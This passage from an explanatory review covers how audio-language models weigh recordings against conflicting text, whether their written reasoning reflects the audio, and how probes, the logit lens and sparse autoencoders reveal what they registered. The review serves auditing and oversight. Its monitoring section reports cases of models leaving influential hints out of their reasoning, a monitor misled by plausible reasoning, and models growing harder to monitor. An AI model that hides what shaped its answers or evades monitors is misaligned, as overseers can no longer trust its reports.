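The researchers also looked at individual questions, counting one as needing audio if a model got it right with the recording and wrong without it. On average, 22.2 to 30.4 per cent of questions met this test, depending on the benchmark. Of these, only 3.0 to 4.2 per cent needed the whole clip, meaning that no single piece of it led to the right answer. On MMAU, that is about 12 in every 1,000 questions.

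The true share is probably higher, because one lucky guess on a single piece removes a question from this group. A model that guessed independently among four options on each of five pieces would get at least one right 76 per cent of the time. A real model's answers to pieces of the same clip are not independent, so lucky guesses probably have a smaller effect, but the study's figures do not correct for them.

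A fragment of the audio is often enough for a model to answer correctly, because the answer may depend on a single word such as "three". But sometimes the meaning depends on the whole call, as when a customer says "three boxes" and a minute later "actually, make it four". A high score on these benchmarks is little evidence that a model can handle such a call.

### Contradicting the recording with text

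When the text and the audio point to different answers, the model's reply shows which one it followed. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, built ALME, a dataset of 57,602 such conflicts in eight languages. Each one pairs a short recording of a volunteer with a transcript in which one detail is wrong. The speaker might say "his three daughters" while the transcript has "his two daughters", and the model has to choose between "three" and "two".

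The prompt warns that the transcript may be incorrect and tells the model to answer from what it hears, so here there is no doubt about which source should take priority. The text dominance ratio is the share of valid answers that follow the transcript anyway:

$$\mathrm{TDR} = \frac{\text{followed text}}{\text{followed text} + \text{followed audio}}$$

A model might follow the wrong transcript because it is bad at following instructions. To check this, Billa had Whisper transcribe the recordings, then gave Gemini and GPT-4o both Whisper's transcript and the wrong one as text, with the same warnings about which to trust. This cascade test used only the 53,747 cases in which Whisper got the disputed detail right.

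| Model | Correct from audio alone | TDR, all languages | TDR, English | TDR, Chinese | TDR in the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 16.6% | 8.1% | 31.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 23.2% | 11.3% | 42.8% | 0.9% |
| Ultravox | 82.2% | 48.8% | 39.2% | 57.6% | Not tested |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 56.2% | Not tested |

Gemini followed incorrect text ten times as often when it conflicted with audio as when it conflicted with other text. For GPT-4o, the ratio was about 26. Billa concludes that the models understand the audio but have trouble weighing it against text.

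Mishearing could explain more of the gap than this conclusion suggests. The cascade test excluded recordings that Whisper got wrong, while the audio test kept those that the models may have misheard. GPT-4o answered 7.3 per cent of questions wrongly from the audio alone. Since a model that missed the word would still guess right about half the time, GPT-4o may have missed it in some 14.6 per cent of cases. If it followed the transcript in all of those, mishearing would account for 14.6 points of its 23.2-point gap. By the same calculation, mishearing would account for 5.6 of Gemini's 16.6 points. That leaves roughly 9 points for GPT-4o and 11 for Gemini unexplained, so Billa's conclusion still holds, but for a smaller effect.

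The differences between languages matter to anyone who buys a system based on English tests. Gemini followed the wrong text about four times as often in Chinese as in English, although it scored almost equally well in the two languages from audio alone, at 96.2 and 97.7 per cent. Qwen2-Audio, by contrast, followed text more often in European languages than in Arabic, Chinese or Japanese.

The prompt also made a large difference. Billa tried four versions with Gemini on the English and Japanese conflicts. Gemini followed the text in 19.0 per cent of cases with the standard warning, 7.9 per cent when told to ignore the transcript completely, and 3.8 per cent when told that someone had deliberately corrupted it. When told to transcribe the recording first and then answer from its own transcription, Gemini followed the text in 33.0 per cent of cases. A firm might well add this step as a safeguard,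 but on this evidence it would make the model follow the text more often. One possible reason is that the model copies parts of the transcript it already has.

The result for the "corrupted" prompt may not show that the model used the recording. With only two options, a model that treats the transcript as wrong can simply pick the other one. To rule this out, an investigator would attach the same warning to correct transcripts and check that the model still gives the right answer.

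Another benchmark, MCR-Bench, tests models without instructing them to prefer the audio. In *When Audio and Text Disagree*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) paired 3,000 audio samples with descriptions that were accurate, false or irrelevant, and told models only that the description might be any of these. On questions about everyday sounds, false descriptions cut Qwen2-Audio's accuracy from 87.5 to 1.5 per cent. Audio Flamingo 2 was least affected, falling from 68.0 to 35.3 per cent. The researchers examined two models' confidence in their answers and found it about the same when the text was false, so a firm could not rely on low confidence to flag these errors.

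Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o date from 2024. *DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested some of their makers' newer models on recordings whose sound conflicts with what the speaker says. When asked for the emotion in a voice whose words suggested a different one, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 6.1 per cent of the time and its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, 2.7 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so something, most likely the words, was pulling these models towards wrong answers. Qwen3-Omni scored 6.0 per cent on emotion but 71.1 per cent on the speaker's age and gender, which shows that a model can pick up some cues in a voice and not others.

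In some *DEAF* tests the spoken words conflict with the voice, in others the written prompt describes the voice wrongly, and the hardest tests combine the two. Qwen3-Omni identified the emotion 25.9 per cent of the time when only the prompt was misleading, and 0.1 per cent of the time when the spoken words were misleading as well. Removing false descriptions from the prompt would therefore solve only part of the problem.

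To test whether a model is sensitive to changes in the sound, an investigator should compare its answers rather than their grades. Xiong and colleagues conclude that models on the benchmark are sensitive, based on how often an answer's grade changes between a recording in which voice and words agree and one in which they conflict. But a model that ignored the voice and always followed the words would give the same answer both times, and that answer would be right for the first recording and wrong for the second.

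These newer results concern emotion, background noise and the speaker's identity. They don't show how often a model from late 2026 would follow a wrong box count in a customer's notes, so the delivery firm should run an ALME-style test on the model it plans to use. The test would need only recordings paired with false notes, in each language the firm's customers speak.

### Adding sound to a task that needs none

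The remaining test checks whether audio changes answers when it should be irrelevant. For example, if a staff member types a question about the case notes while hold music plays on the line, the music should not affect the answer. Average accuracy is a poor way to check this, because errors the sound causes can offset those it corrects.

Overall accuracy can hide the effect of audio on individual answers. *Selective Listening* (Sun, Xu and Dou, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on the 14,042 written questions of MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, first without audio and then with unrelated environmental sounds. Accuracy barely changed, from 67.42 to 67.58 per cent, but the influence rate, the share of answers that changed between right and wrong, was 11.80 per cent.

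The two figures together reveal how many answers went each way. Let $g$ be the share of questions that went from wrong to right and $l$ the share that went from right to wrong. Then

$$g + l = 11.80\%, \qquad g - l = 67.58\% - 67.42\% = 0.16\%$$

Adding the equations and halving gives $g = 5.98$ per cent, and subtracting gives $l = 5.82$ per cent. The sound therefore turned about 840 wrong answers into right ones and about 817 right answers into wrong ones, and the gains don't help the customers whose answers became wrong.

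The influence rate excludes changes from one wrong answer to another. Sun and colleagues' second measure, the answer flip rate, includes them and was 16.06 per cent. The difference between the two rates, 4.26 percentage points, represents about 600 answers that changed but were wrong both times. Other models were less stable. With the same kind of sound, Phi-4-Multimodal's accuracy fell from 63.99 to 57.28 per cent, and 39.56 per cent of its answers changed.

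Some answers may change for reasons unrelated to the sound. Qwen2.5-Omni always chose its most probable next token, so random sampling cannot explain its results. Voxtral Mini, another model in the study, sampled its answers with some randomness, so part of its 37.53 per cent flip rate could be variation that would appear if it answered the same question twice. For such a model, the investigator should first run the test twice without audio and count how many answers change. It would also help to count how many change after an equally irrelevant edit to the text, such as an extra greeting. If these counts are similar to the number that change when audio is added, the model is unstable in general and audio is not a special problem.

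As a remedy, Li and colleagues told models to focus on whichever input contained useful information, but this made little consistent difference. Taking the most common of eight answers cut Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's influence rate with silence from 10.16 to 4.32 per cent, but it requires eight times as many generations. Sun and colleagues built a gate inside the model that weakens the audio signal when the instructions do not call for listening.

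### Missed or overruled

None of these tests can show the delivery firm whether its assistant missed the word "three" or detected it but followed the notes instead. Asking the model what it heard gives some evidence.

*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four commercial voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in the role of a bank officer confirming a transfer. When the caller approved the transfer in a frightened voice, the systems let it go ahead in 19 of 20 runs. Yet three of the four could usually tell the frightened voice from a calm one when asked about it. The fourth, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, called the speaker frightened in all 20 runs with the frightened recording and in all 20 with the calm one. If only the frightened recording had been tested, it would have appeared to detect fear perfectly.

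Mangla found a similar gap on a larger scale. In the disconnection scenario, all four leading systems identified the medical monitor when asked about the sound, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway. Mangla estimates that perfect recognition of such cues would raise these systems' scores by 0.04, while always acting correctly on the cues they recognise would raise them by 0.28. Most of these systems' failures therefore seem to come from not acting correctly on cues they recognised.

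Billa's retraining experiments also suggest that the audio input is not the main cause of text dominance. Retraining only Ultravox's adapter on conflicts between sound and text raised the model's text dominance ratio from 49.4 to 75.9 per cent, while retraining part of its language model lowered the ratio to 25.5 per cent. But both versions became about 25 percentage points less accurate on audio alone, so the retraining changed more than how the model handles conflicts.

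All this evidence comes from comparing separate runs. A model that names the sound of a monitor when asked about background noise may not have registered it while handling the customer's request, because the question can change what the model extracts from the recording. Likewise, if the assistant answers "three" once the firm removes the case notes, the word was audible and the model can recognise it, but the model may not have recognised it in the original call, when the notes were in its prompt.

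## Checking whether the model's written reasoning follows the audio

If the model wrote out its reasoning, or chain of thought, during the original call, that text may serve as evidence. An explanation such as "The caller says three boxes, but the record takes precedence" would give the delivery firm an account of that call without the firm having to run it again or look inside the model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers invest in reading such text for signs of misbehaviour, but warns that this method misses some misbehaviour and that later development decisions could make it less useful.

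An explanation is faithful to the audio if what it reports about the recording comes from the recording. The model's explanation would fail this test if the model wrote "The caller says five boxes" because it copied the number from the notes. An explanation is faithful to the answer if the answer depends on it, which would not be the case if the model described the call correctly but had settled on its answer before writing anything.

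### Changing the sound and comparing explanations

*Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (Mousavi, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of faithfulness in two open models, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. The questions came from the benchmarks MMAU, MMAR and SAKURA, the last of which covers animal sounds and speakers' language, gender and emotion. The models reasoned step by step about each recording, then again about an altered version. A separate language model rated the similarity of the two explanations from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (identical in meaning).

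Both models' answers and explanations changed sharply only when white noise was louder than the recording or random gaps covered more than 60 per cent of it. Complete silence is the most informative condition, because any sound a model describes in that case is invented.

| Similarity to the original explanation | 20% of the recording silenced | All of it silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3, MMAU | 4.41 | 3.65 |
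| Audio Flamingo 3, spoken language | 4.32 | 2.63 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAU | 4.45 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, spoken language | 4.62 | 2.40 |

Audio Flamingo 3 often kept describing sounds when there were none, while Qwen2.5-Omni frequently wrote that it could not hear anything. Mousavi and colleagues treat Audio Flamingo 3's score of 3.65 on MMAU as a sign of invented reasoning.

That score is hard to interpret, though, because both explanations answer the same question and will repeat whatever it implies. If the question mentions a moo, for example, both will mention a cow. Audio Flamingo 3 can answer most MMAU questions without audio, so its explanations would often stay similar for this reason alone. Silence lowered the scores much more on questions about spoken language, whose wording presumably contains fewer clues. Qwen2.5-Omni still scored 3.39 on MMAU even though it often states that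 it heard nothing, but it may have done so less often on that benchmark.

The study does not measure how similar the explanations are when the same question is asked about unrelated recordings, which would show how much similarity comes from the question alone. An auditor could avoid this problem by counting how many explanations of a silent recording describe a specific sound.

In another test, a synthetic voice repeated a wrong answer over the recording, no louder than the original sound. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on animal sounds fell from about 75 to about 25 per cent. Its explanations also changed more when the voice gave a wrong answer (similarity score 3.04) than when it gave the right one (4.25). The model used the audio, but it gave the spoken words more weight than the animal sounds. Firms whose customers call with a television on in the background should test for this.

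Mousavi and colleagues also used questions that require both speech and background sound, and silenced one or the other. Scores fell further without the background. The researchers think this is probably because the models invented background details to fit the words, rather than because they depended more on the background.

### Changing the explanation and comparing answers

To test whether the model's reasoning was faithful to its answer, the researchers kept the recording the same and edited the reasoning before the model gave its final answer. They used four kinds of edit that earlier researchers had developed for text models.

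| Edit to the reasoning | What it suggests if the answer stays the same |
|---|---|
| Cut off the end | The model had settled on its answer before it finished writing |
| Replace words with meaningless filler | The model benefits from extra computation, whatever the words say |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The answer does not depend on the stated steps |
| Paraphrase the text | The model relies on the meaning and not on hidden cues in the wording |

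Paraphrasing the reasoning almost never changed the answers. The other three edits did, and they changed more answers when they damaged more of the reasoning. So both models' answers depended on the meaning of their written reasoning, even when that reasoning had little basis in the sound.

Because of this dependence, once a model has written "The caller says five boxes", that sentence can outweigh the sound. This may have happened when Gemini had to transcribe recordings first. In the caller example, the explanation would correctly show how the model got from "the caller says five" to "five", but not that the first "five" came from the case notes.

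### Scoring the explanations themselves

ARIA-Rubrics, which Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced, is a way to score explanations without a human-written model answer. The prompt tells the model to list the sounds it hears, interpret them, reason about them and then answer. One of the six metrics checks the list against the recording:

$$\mathrm{AGS} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i=1}^{|E|} \mathrm{sim}(e_i, a)$$

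Here $E$ is the set of sounds listed, $a$ is the recording, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is a similarity score from CLAP, a separate network that matches sounds with descriptions. If the model lists rain and a barking dog for a clip that contains only rain, the dog should lower the average. The other five metrics measure:

- how closely each step relates to the one before
- how specific the steps are
- whether they make the correct answer more predictable
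- whether each step follows logically from the last
- how much of the vocabulary concerns sound

The overall score is the plain average of the six. On MMAR, nine models scored between 0.44 and 0.58, with GPT-4o-audio the highest.

Only one of the six metrics uses the recording, so an explanation that scored zero on it and full marks on the rest would still get 0.83. Another metric requires the correct answer, which a firm does not have during a live call. The metric that uses the recording would probably not help with box counts, since "male voice, speech" matches a caller who says "three" as well as one who says "five".

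ARIA scores correlated with human ratings at 0.67, and the sound check alone correlated at 0.56. The paper describes the human study as 450 explanations and 45 raters in one place and as 90 explanations and nine raters in another. The p-values for most of the individual metrics match a sample of 18, which is how many averages nine models on two benchmarks would produce. If the correlations were calculated from those averages, ARIA ranks models roughly as people do, but this is little evidence that it can tell a valid explanation from an invalid one on a particular call.

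Li and colleagues also show that supplied reasoning can easily sway a model. When they gave seven open models empty reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, the models' accuracy on MMAR fell from between 17.7 and 44.3 per cent to between 0.2 and 10.2 per cent. With irrelevant reasoning that contained no answer, Qwen2.5-Omni still scored 39.5 per cent, compared with its usual 44.3.

The two studies disagree about what a model should do with false reasoning. Mousavi and colleagues count keeping the original answer as unfaithful, while Li and colleagues count going back to the audio and rejecting the false account as good reasoning. In one of their examples, the recording was of a parrot, but the supplied reasoning described low-pitched hooting. Gemini 2.5 Flash and AudSemThinker, an open model, both correctly answered "parrot". Gemini's explanation accounts for its answer, because it wrote that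 it also heard squawks and speech-like sounds. AudSemThinker's does not, because it wrote that the hooting was characteristic of a tiger. An overseer should accept a model's departure from false reasoning if the model cites something in the recording that justifies it.

### Training models to reason about sound

*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B became less accurate on audio tasks as its reasoning grew longer, and often did worse than with no reasoning. In text tasks, by contrast, longer reasoning usually helps.

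The StepFun-Audio Team's *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025) identifies "textual surrogate reasoning" as a problem, in which a model reasons as if from a transcript or caption. For example, it might call a song sad because the lyrics mention sadness, and ignore the minor key and falling melody. The team traces the problem to training on reasoning examples that came from text models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, similarly note that developers often construct such examples from captions.

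To fix this, the StepFun team had its model answer questions that require attention to features such as pitch, rhythm and timbre. It kept the responses that mentioned such features, contained coherent reasoning and reached the right answer. It then trained the model on those responses and repeated the process. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning, giving the model 0.8 points for a correct answer and 0.2 for including any reasoning at all.

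This procedure rewards explanations that refer to sound, but neither the filter nor the points depend on whether those explanations describe the sound accurately. In one published example, the model analyses a pop song and writes that it is listening again and tapping its foot. It then gives the key as C-sharp minor and the tempo as about 72 beats per minute. The model cannot tap a foot, and the report does not check the key or the tempo.

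It is unclear from the benchmark results whether the model uses sound better than its predecessor. Step-Audio-R1 scored 98.7 per cent on Big Bench Audio, up from its predecessor's 59.1, but a transcript would probably be enough for this test of multi-step logic. On MMAU, which covers music and environmental sounds as well as speech, it scored 77.7 per cent and its predecessor 78.0. When the model was not rewarded for including reasoning, its explanations shrank by about half during training, but its MMAU score was only 1.2 points lower than with the reward.

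The StepFun-Audio Team also trained the model to stop replying that it cannot hear, which cut such replies from 6.76 to 0.02 per cent on a set of questions about audio. Those replies were wrong, because the model does take in sound. But "I cannot hear anything" is the right response to silent audio, and the published evaluation does not test whether the model can still give it.

Later work addresses part of this gap. *Audio-DeepThinker* (2026) describes a reward that depends on whether the reasoning steps rest on specific acoustic evidence. Wu and colleagues instead replaced written reasoning with internal vectors that the model learns from the sound. Their model scored 2.70 percentage points higher on MMAU-mini and 9.10 higher on MMAR than a model that reasons in text. If developers adopt that approach, overseers will have less reasoning to read.

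### Written reasoning as an oversight tool

Research on text models and agents suggests that written reasoning is useful but incomplete. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors catch more misbehaviour when they read a model's reasoning than when they see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is usually more informative.

Models' written reasoning can also omit things that influenced their answers. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers put hints in test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Zaman and Srivastava objected in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted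 as faithful by other measures. The delivery firm's case notes are such a hint, so the assistant may have used them even if its explanation never mentions them.

A plausible explanation can mislead a monitor. Exame also describes a security simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the runs that contained violations when it reviewed only the model's actions, and 51 per cent when it could also read the full reasoning. OpenAI has not said how many runs this covers or why the monitor did worse with the reasoning.

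In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening. For instance, a Chinese press report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says models can solve harder maths problems without writing down any steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining and some changes in architecture. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can give models more control over what their reasoning contains. It calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to get harder as models improve.

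Training can instead make a model's reasoning more relevant to its final answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that did this by rewarding reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. For an audio model, this would strengthen the link between explanation and answer, which was already strong in Mousavi's tests, but would not by itself strengthen the link between explanation and sound.

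### How much weight to give an explanation

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring reasoning as a sequence of conditions, where the first unmet condition shows where monitoring first failed. The delivery firm can check its assistant's explanations in the same way.

1. Find out what the text is. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives developers summaries of its models' reasoning and withholds the original. A summary can suggest what to test, but the firm should not treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer.
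2. Replace the caller's speech with silence and leave the case notes in the prompt. If explanations still report what the caller said, give no weight to their descriptions of calls.
3. Put "four" in place of "three" in the recording. The explanation should now report "four". If it reports "five", the number probably came from the notes.
4. If the system allows it, change the number in the written reasoning and leave the recording alone. The answer should change too, or the model should point to the recording and correct the number. If the answer stays the same without comment, the explanation may still be a usable record of the caller's words, but it does not explain the answer.
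5. If the explanations pass, use them to choose which calls to review and which fault to look for first. Before anyone changes an order because of an explanation, they should play the recording and check the words it attributes to the caller.

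## Finding what the model has registered from the sound

When an assistant writes no reasoning, or its reasoning fails these checks, an auditor with the model's weights can look for the caller's "three" in its activations. Researchers mostly use three methods. A probe tests for something the auditor chose in advance, such as which number the caller said. The logit lens converts an activation into a ranked list of words. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into features, which someone must then name.

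### Probes

To build a probe for the delivery call, the auditor collects several hundred recordings in which callers say "three" or "five", runs the model on each, and saves an activation vector $h$ from one layer. The probe estimates the probability that the caller said "three":

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\beta^{\top} h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The auditor trains the probe on some of the recordings to set the weights $\beta$ and the constant $b$, then tests it on the rest. If the probe does well, a weighted sum of that layer's activations is enough to tell the two words apart.

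The result depends on which layer and positions the auditor chooses. For example, averaging over all fifty audio tokens of the call would dilute the information in the four or so that cover the number. The choice of recordings matters even more, because training will pick up any difference between the two groups. If one caller supplied all the recordings of "three", the probe could succeed by detecting that caller's voice.

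A typical error of probes is to detect something that merely accompanies the property being tested. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) trained probes on CosyVoice3, a system that generates speech with a small language model. From the eighth layer on, their probes for laughter, emotion and accent were almost perfect. But the Welsh and New Zealand accents had only one speaker each, and the researchers acknowledge that those probes may partly have identified the speaker. The neutral clips also came from a different collection from the clips of laughter, emotions and accents, so some of the probes' success could reflect recording conditions.

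In *VocalGrad*, Ryu and Yanaka (2026) largely avoided this problem by making every version of a clip from the same recording. They took 100 short clips of people reading aloud and made versions of each in which one property, such as volume, pitch, speaking speed or background noise, increases or decreases over the course of the clip. They then asked Gemini 3 Flash and four open models which way the property changed. Because every clip has versions in both directions, neither the words nor the voice reveals the answer. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Human listeners were right 94.4 per cent of the time, and the best model, Kimi-Audio, 51.8 per cent.

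The probes gave different results. Ryu and Yanaka trained them on the four open models, using speakers and sentences that did not appear in the test. They cut each clip into 16 segments and averaged the activations within each, so that a probe could compare the start of the clip with the end. For volume, background noise and roughness (the graininess of low-quality digital audio), the probes were almost perfect even at the last layer. For properties such as pitch and speaking speed, the direction of change was easiest to read in early layers and harder to read in later ones.

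This difference matters for repairs. When the researchers retrained only Kimi-Audio's output layer, which converts the last vector into word scores, its accuracy rose to between 88 and 99 per cent on volume, noise and roughness. On pitch it rose to only 57.0 per cent, and reached 98.7 per cent only when they retrained layers throughout the model. A call centre whose model misses that a customer is getting louder may therefore need a much smaller repair than one whose model misses that a voice is rising in pitch. However, the output layer computes weighted sums, as the probes do, so retraining it is much like building a probe into the model and does not independently confirm the probes' results.

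### The logit lens

A probe finds only what someone has trained it to find. The logit lens requires no training, because it reuses the step by which the model itself chooses words:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\big)$$

The lens applies this step to a vector $h$ from a layer before the last. In the formula, norm rescales the vector, the matrix $W_U$ gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An auditor can then check how high "three" ranks at the audio tokens where the caller says it.

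The lens can miss a word that a layer contains, because earlier layers may store information in a form that this last step cannot convert into words. It can also rank a word high for reasons unrelated to the recording. This second error depends on where the auditor looks, since each position can draw only on earlier ones. If the case notes come before the call in the prompt, the audio tokens can already contain a "five" copied from the notes.

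In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026), Fan, Li and colleagues used the lens on Qwen3-Omni to look for concepts that the model infers from sound before it answers. They say an earlier study, *AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025), tracked how simpler attributes, such as a speaker's gender or emotion, develop across the layers. Fan and colleagues put the audio before the question and answer options, so concepts found at the audio tokens could not have come from those options.

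Fan and colleagues based their search on an account of text models by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026). As they summarise it, early layers process the input and late layers prepare the output. Layers between about 35 and 80 per cent of the way through contain a small set of concepts that can be read as words and that the model uses in later computation. Gurnee and colleagues call this a global workspace, a term from theories of consciousness. Fan and colleagues use the term only to describe the function and make no claim about experience.

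Gurnee and colleagues had tested text, code and images but not sound. They mapped the workspace with their own method, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Fan and colleagues used the logit lens as a substitute that needs less computation, though they regard the Jacobian lens as more faithful to the model.

#### Swapping the sound under identical text

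The main test used 140 clips from the MMAU benchmark, each with a multiple-choice question. For every answer option, the researchers recorded the best rank that its first token reached at any audio position in a given band of layers. The option with the best rank counted as the lens's prediction. They used the best rank instead of an average because only 4 to 30 per cent of audio positions showed the relevant concept in the clips they examined, and averaging would have hidden it.

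To test whether the sound was responsible, they changed only the waveform and kept the question and options the same. The table shows how often the lens's prediction was correct; chance is 25 per cent.

| Layers | Correct recording | Another recording of the same kind | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.0% | 31.8% | 38.0% |
| Middle | 40.0% | 32.2% | 21.8% |
| Late | 48.9% | 26.3% | 34.7% |

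In the middle layers, the correct recording beat silence by 18.2 percentage points. This comparison overstates the advantage, because the silent clips had fewer audio tokens and so fewer chances of a good rank. The advantage was 7.8 points over the recordings of the same kind, which had nearly as many tokens as the correct ones. That difference is still unlikely to be chance (p = 0.015), so the lens was picking up something from the sound.

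The case for a special workspace in the middle layers is weaker. When the baseline was another recording, the advantage was 9.2 points in the early layers, 22.6 in the late layers, and smallest in the middle layers. The middle layers stand out only when the baseline is silence. Fan and colleagues, who report both comparisons, conclude that the audio signal is easiest to separate from the baseline in the middle layers, though it is not strongest there.

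They also compared the correct recording with silence layer by layer. The gap became significant around the sixth of the network's 48 layers, and it was significant at 37 of the 49 depths they tested. This suggests that sound starts to become readable as words early in the network, but the starting point might move if the silent baseline had as many audio tokens as the recording.

Even with the correct recording, the right answer's median rank was 2,297 out of 152,064 tokens, compared with 5,040 with another recording and 26,241 with silence. An auditor who looked only at the top ten tokens would usually miss the right answer.

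#### The Nixon clip

One of the paper's examples is a clip with the question of which president was forced to resign. When asked to transcribe it, Qwen3-Omni produced only a garbled fragment. When asked to describe it, the model mentioned a president and other politicians, but not Nixon, Watergate or a scandal. Yet at the audio tokens, "water" and "gate" ranked first at neighbouring positions, "scandal" ranked first from the earliest layers, and "president" and "Nixon" reached first place deeper in the network. Fan and colleagues interpret this as the model inferring the person from the event without writing down any of the steps.

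A simpler explanation is that the narrator said "Watergate scandal" and the lens picked up words that the model had registered but failed to transcribe. The lens showed two halves of a word at neighbouring positions, as one would expect if someone had spoken it. The researchers acknowledge that a failed transcription does not prove that nobody said the words. A person could settle the question by listening to the clip. Only the earlier explanation would show the model reasoning silently, but either would be useful to an overseer, because the model's transcript would have been a poor guide to what it had registered.

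In a clip about the Kennedy assassination, the model transcribed "assassination" and "president", so the researchers did not count either word as an inference.

To test whether the lens would surface almost any word, they searched its output on ten clips for ten unrelated words, such as "banana" and "umbrella". The relevant concept appeared at between 1 and 34 per cent of the combinations of audio position and middle layer, depending on the clip, and the unrelated words at 0.12 per cent. The one visible exception was "trumpet", which appeared at 1.3 per cent for a clip of a cracking whip, perhaps because the two sounds begin in a similar way. The control shows that the lens rarely surfaces random words, but it doesn't test for related words that are misleading. In the delivery call, the auditor should therefore compare "three" with other numbers rather than with an unrelated word such as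 "banana".

An auditor also has to search in more than one language. Although the clips and questions were in English, 38.5 per cent of the top-ranked words in the middle layers were Chinese. The Chinese word for music ranked first in 30 per cent of music clips and 6 per cent of other clips, so its rank depended on the sound and not just on how common the token is. A search for "three" should therefore include "3" and "三".

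#### From reading to use, and the limits

Fan and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether the model used the information. They took ten clips that the model answered correctly with the audio and incorrectly with the audio blanked out, then copied activations at the audio tokens from the intact run into the blanked run. Copying the early layers restored all ten correct answers, copying the middle layers restored nine, and copying the late layers restored none. So the model needed information from the audio tokens and had passed it on before the last fifth of the network. But copying the middle layers at the text positions also restored nine answers, because those positions had by then drawn on the audio. The test therefore does not show that the model worked out the answer in the middle layers at the audio tokens.

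The researchers state other limits. They used the logit lens rather than the Jacobian lens, and they studied one family of models with a small set of mostly non-speech clips. Lens readings from early layers are noisy, so the appearance of "scandal" in the earliest layers for the Nixon clip is hard to interpret. They expect the logit lens to miss concepts more often than it shows false ones. They have not yet tested whether it can reveal decisions that matter for safety, such as a refusal or a call to an outside tool, before the model acts.

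### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can help when an auditor does not know what to look for. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, such as a dog's bark and a certain vowel. The autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses each activation vector $h$ as a few active features out of thousands, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

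TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and constants $b$ to minimise $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$, the squared distance between $h$ and the rebuilt vector $\hat{h}$. This objective does not require a feature to have a meaning people would recognise. The auditor chooses how many features there are and how many can be active at once, then has to work out what each one stands for.

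Which features an autoencoder finds also depends partly on chance. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (*AudioSAE*, 2026) trained autoencoders with 6,144 features on the encoders of Whisper and HuBERT, another speech model. They repeated the training from a different random start and checked which features were active on mostly the same inputs in both runs. At HuBERT's last layer, 3,164 features (about half) had a counterpart in the second run, but at the first layer only 419 (7 per cent) did. Before relying on a feature, an auditor should check that it reappears when the training is repeated.

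A single feature rarely carries a whole concept. In recordings of people saying the letters of the alphabet, Aparin and colleagues had to remove 1,152 features, or 19 per cent, before a classifier could hardly detect the letter A. The classifier could still tell other vowels apart until they had removed more than 27 per cent, so the features separated the vowels to some extent. Erasing a speaker's accent took about 2,000 features. In text models, removing a few tens can be enough to erase a concept such as gender. If an auditor switches off one feature named "three" and the answer stays the same, the model may still have used hundreds of other features that carry the word.

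#### Why audio features are hard to name

Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, automated the naming of features in Qwen2-Audio's language model. They ran about 118,000 clips through it and scored each clip for each feature:

$$r = \mu \times c$$

Here $\mu$ is the feature's average activation over the clip and $c$ is the share of the clip's tokens at which the feature is active. Their product is higher when the feature is strongly active through much of the clip than when it has a single brief peak. An audio-language model then captioned the four highest-scoring clips, and a text model summarised what the captions had in common.

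The resulting feature names matched the labels of a separate set of sounds with an F1 score of 0.60 out of 1. This score combines the share of names that were right with the share of labels they covered. Names for the model's raw neurons scored 0.08. Experts who listened to the clips rated the names of 50 features 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for the names of raw neurons.

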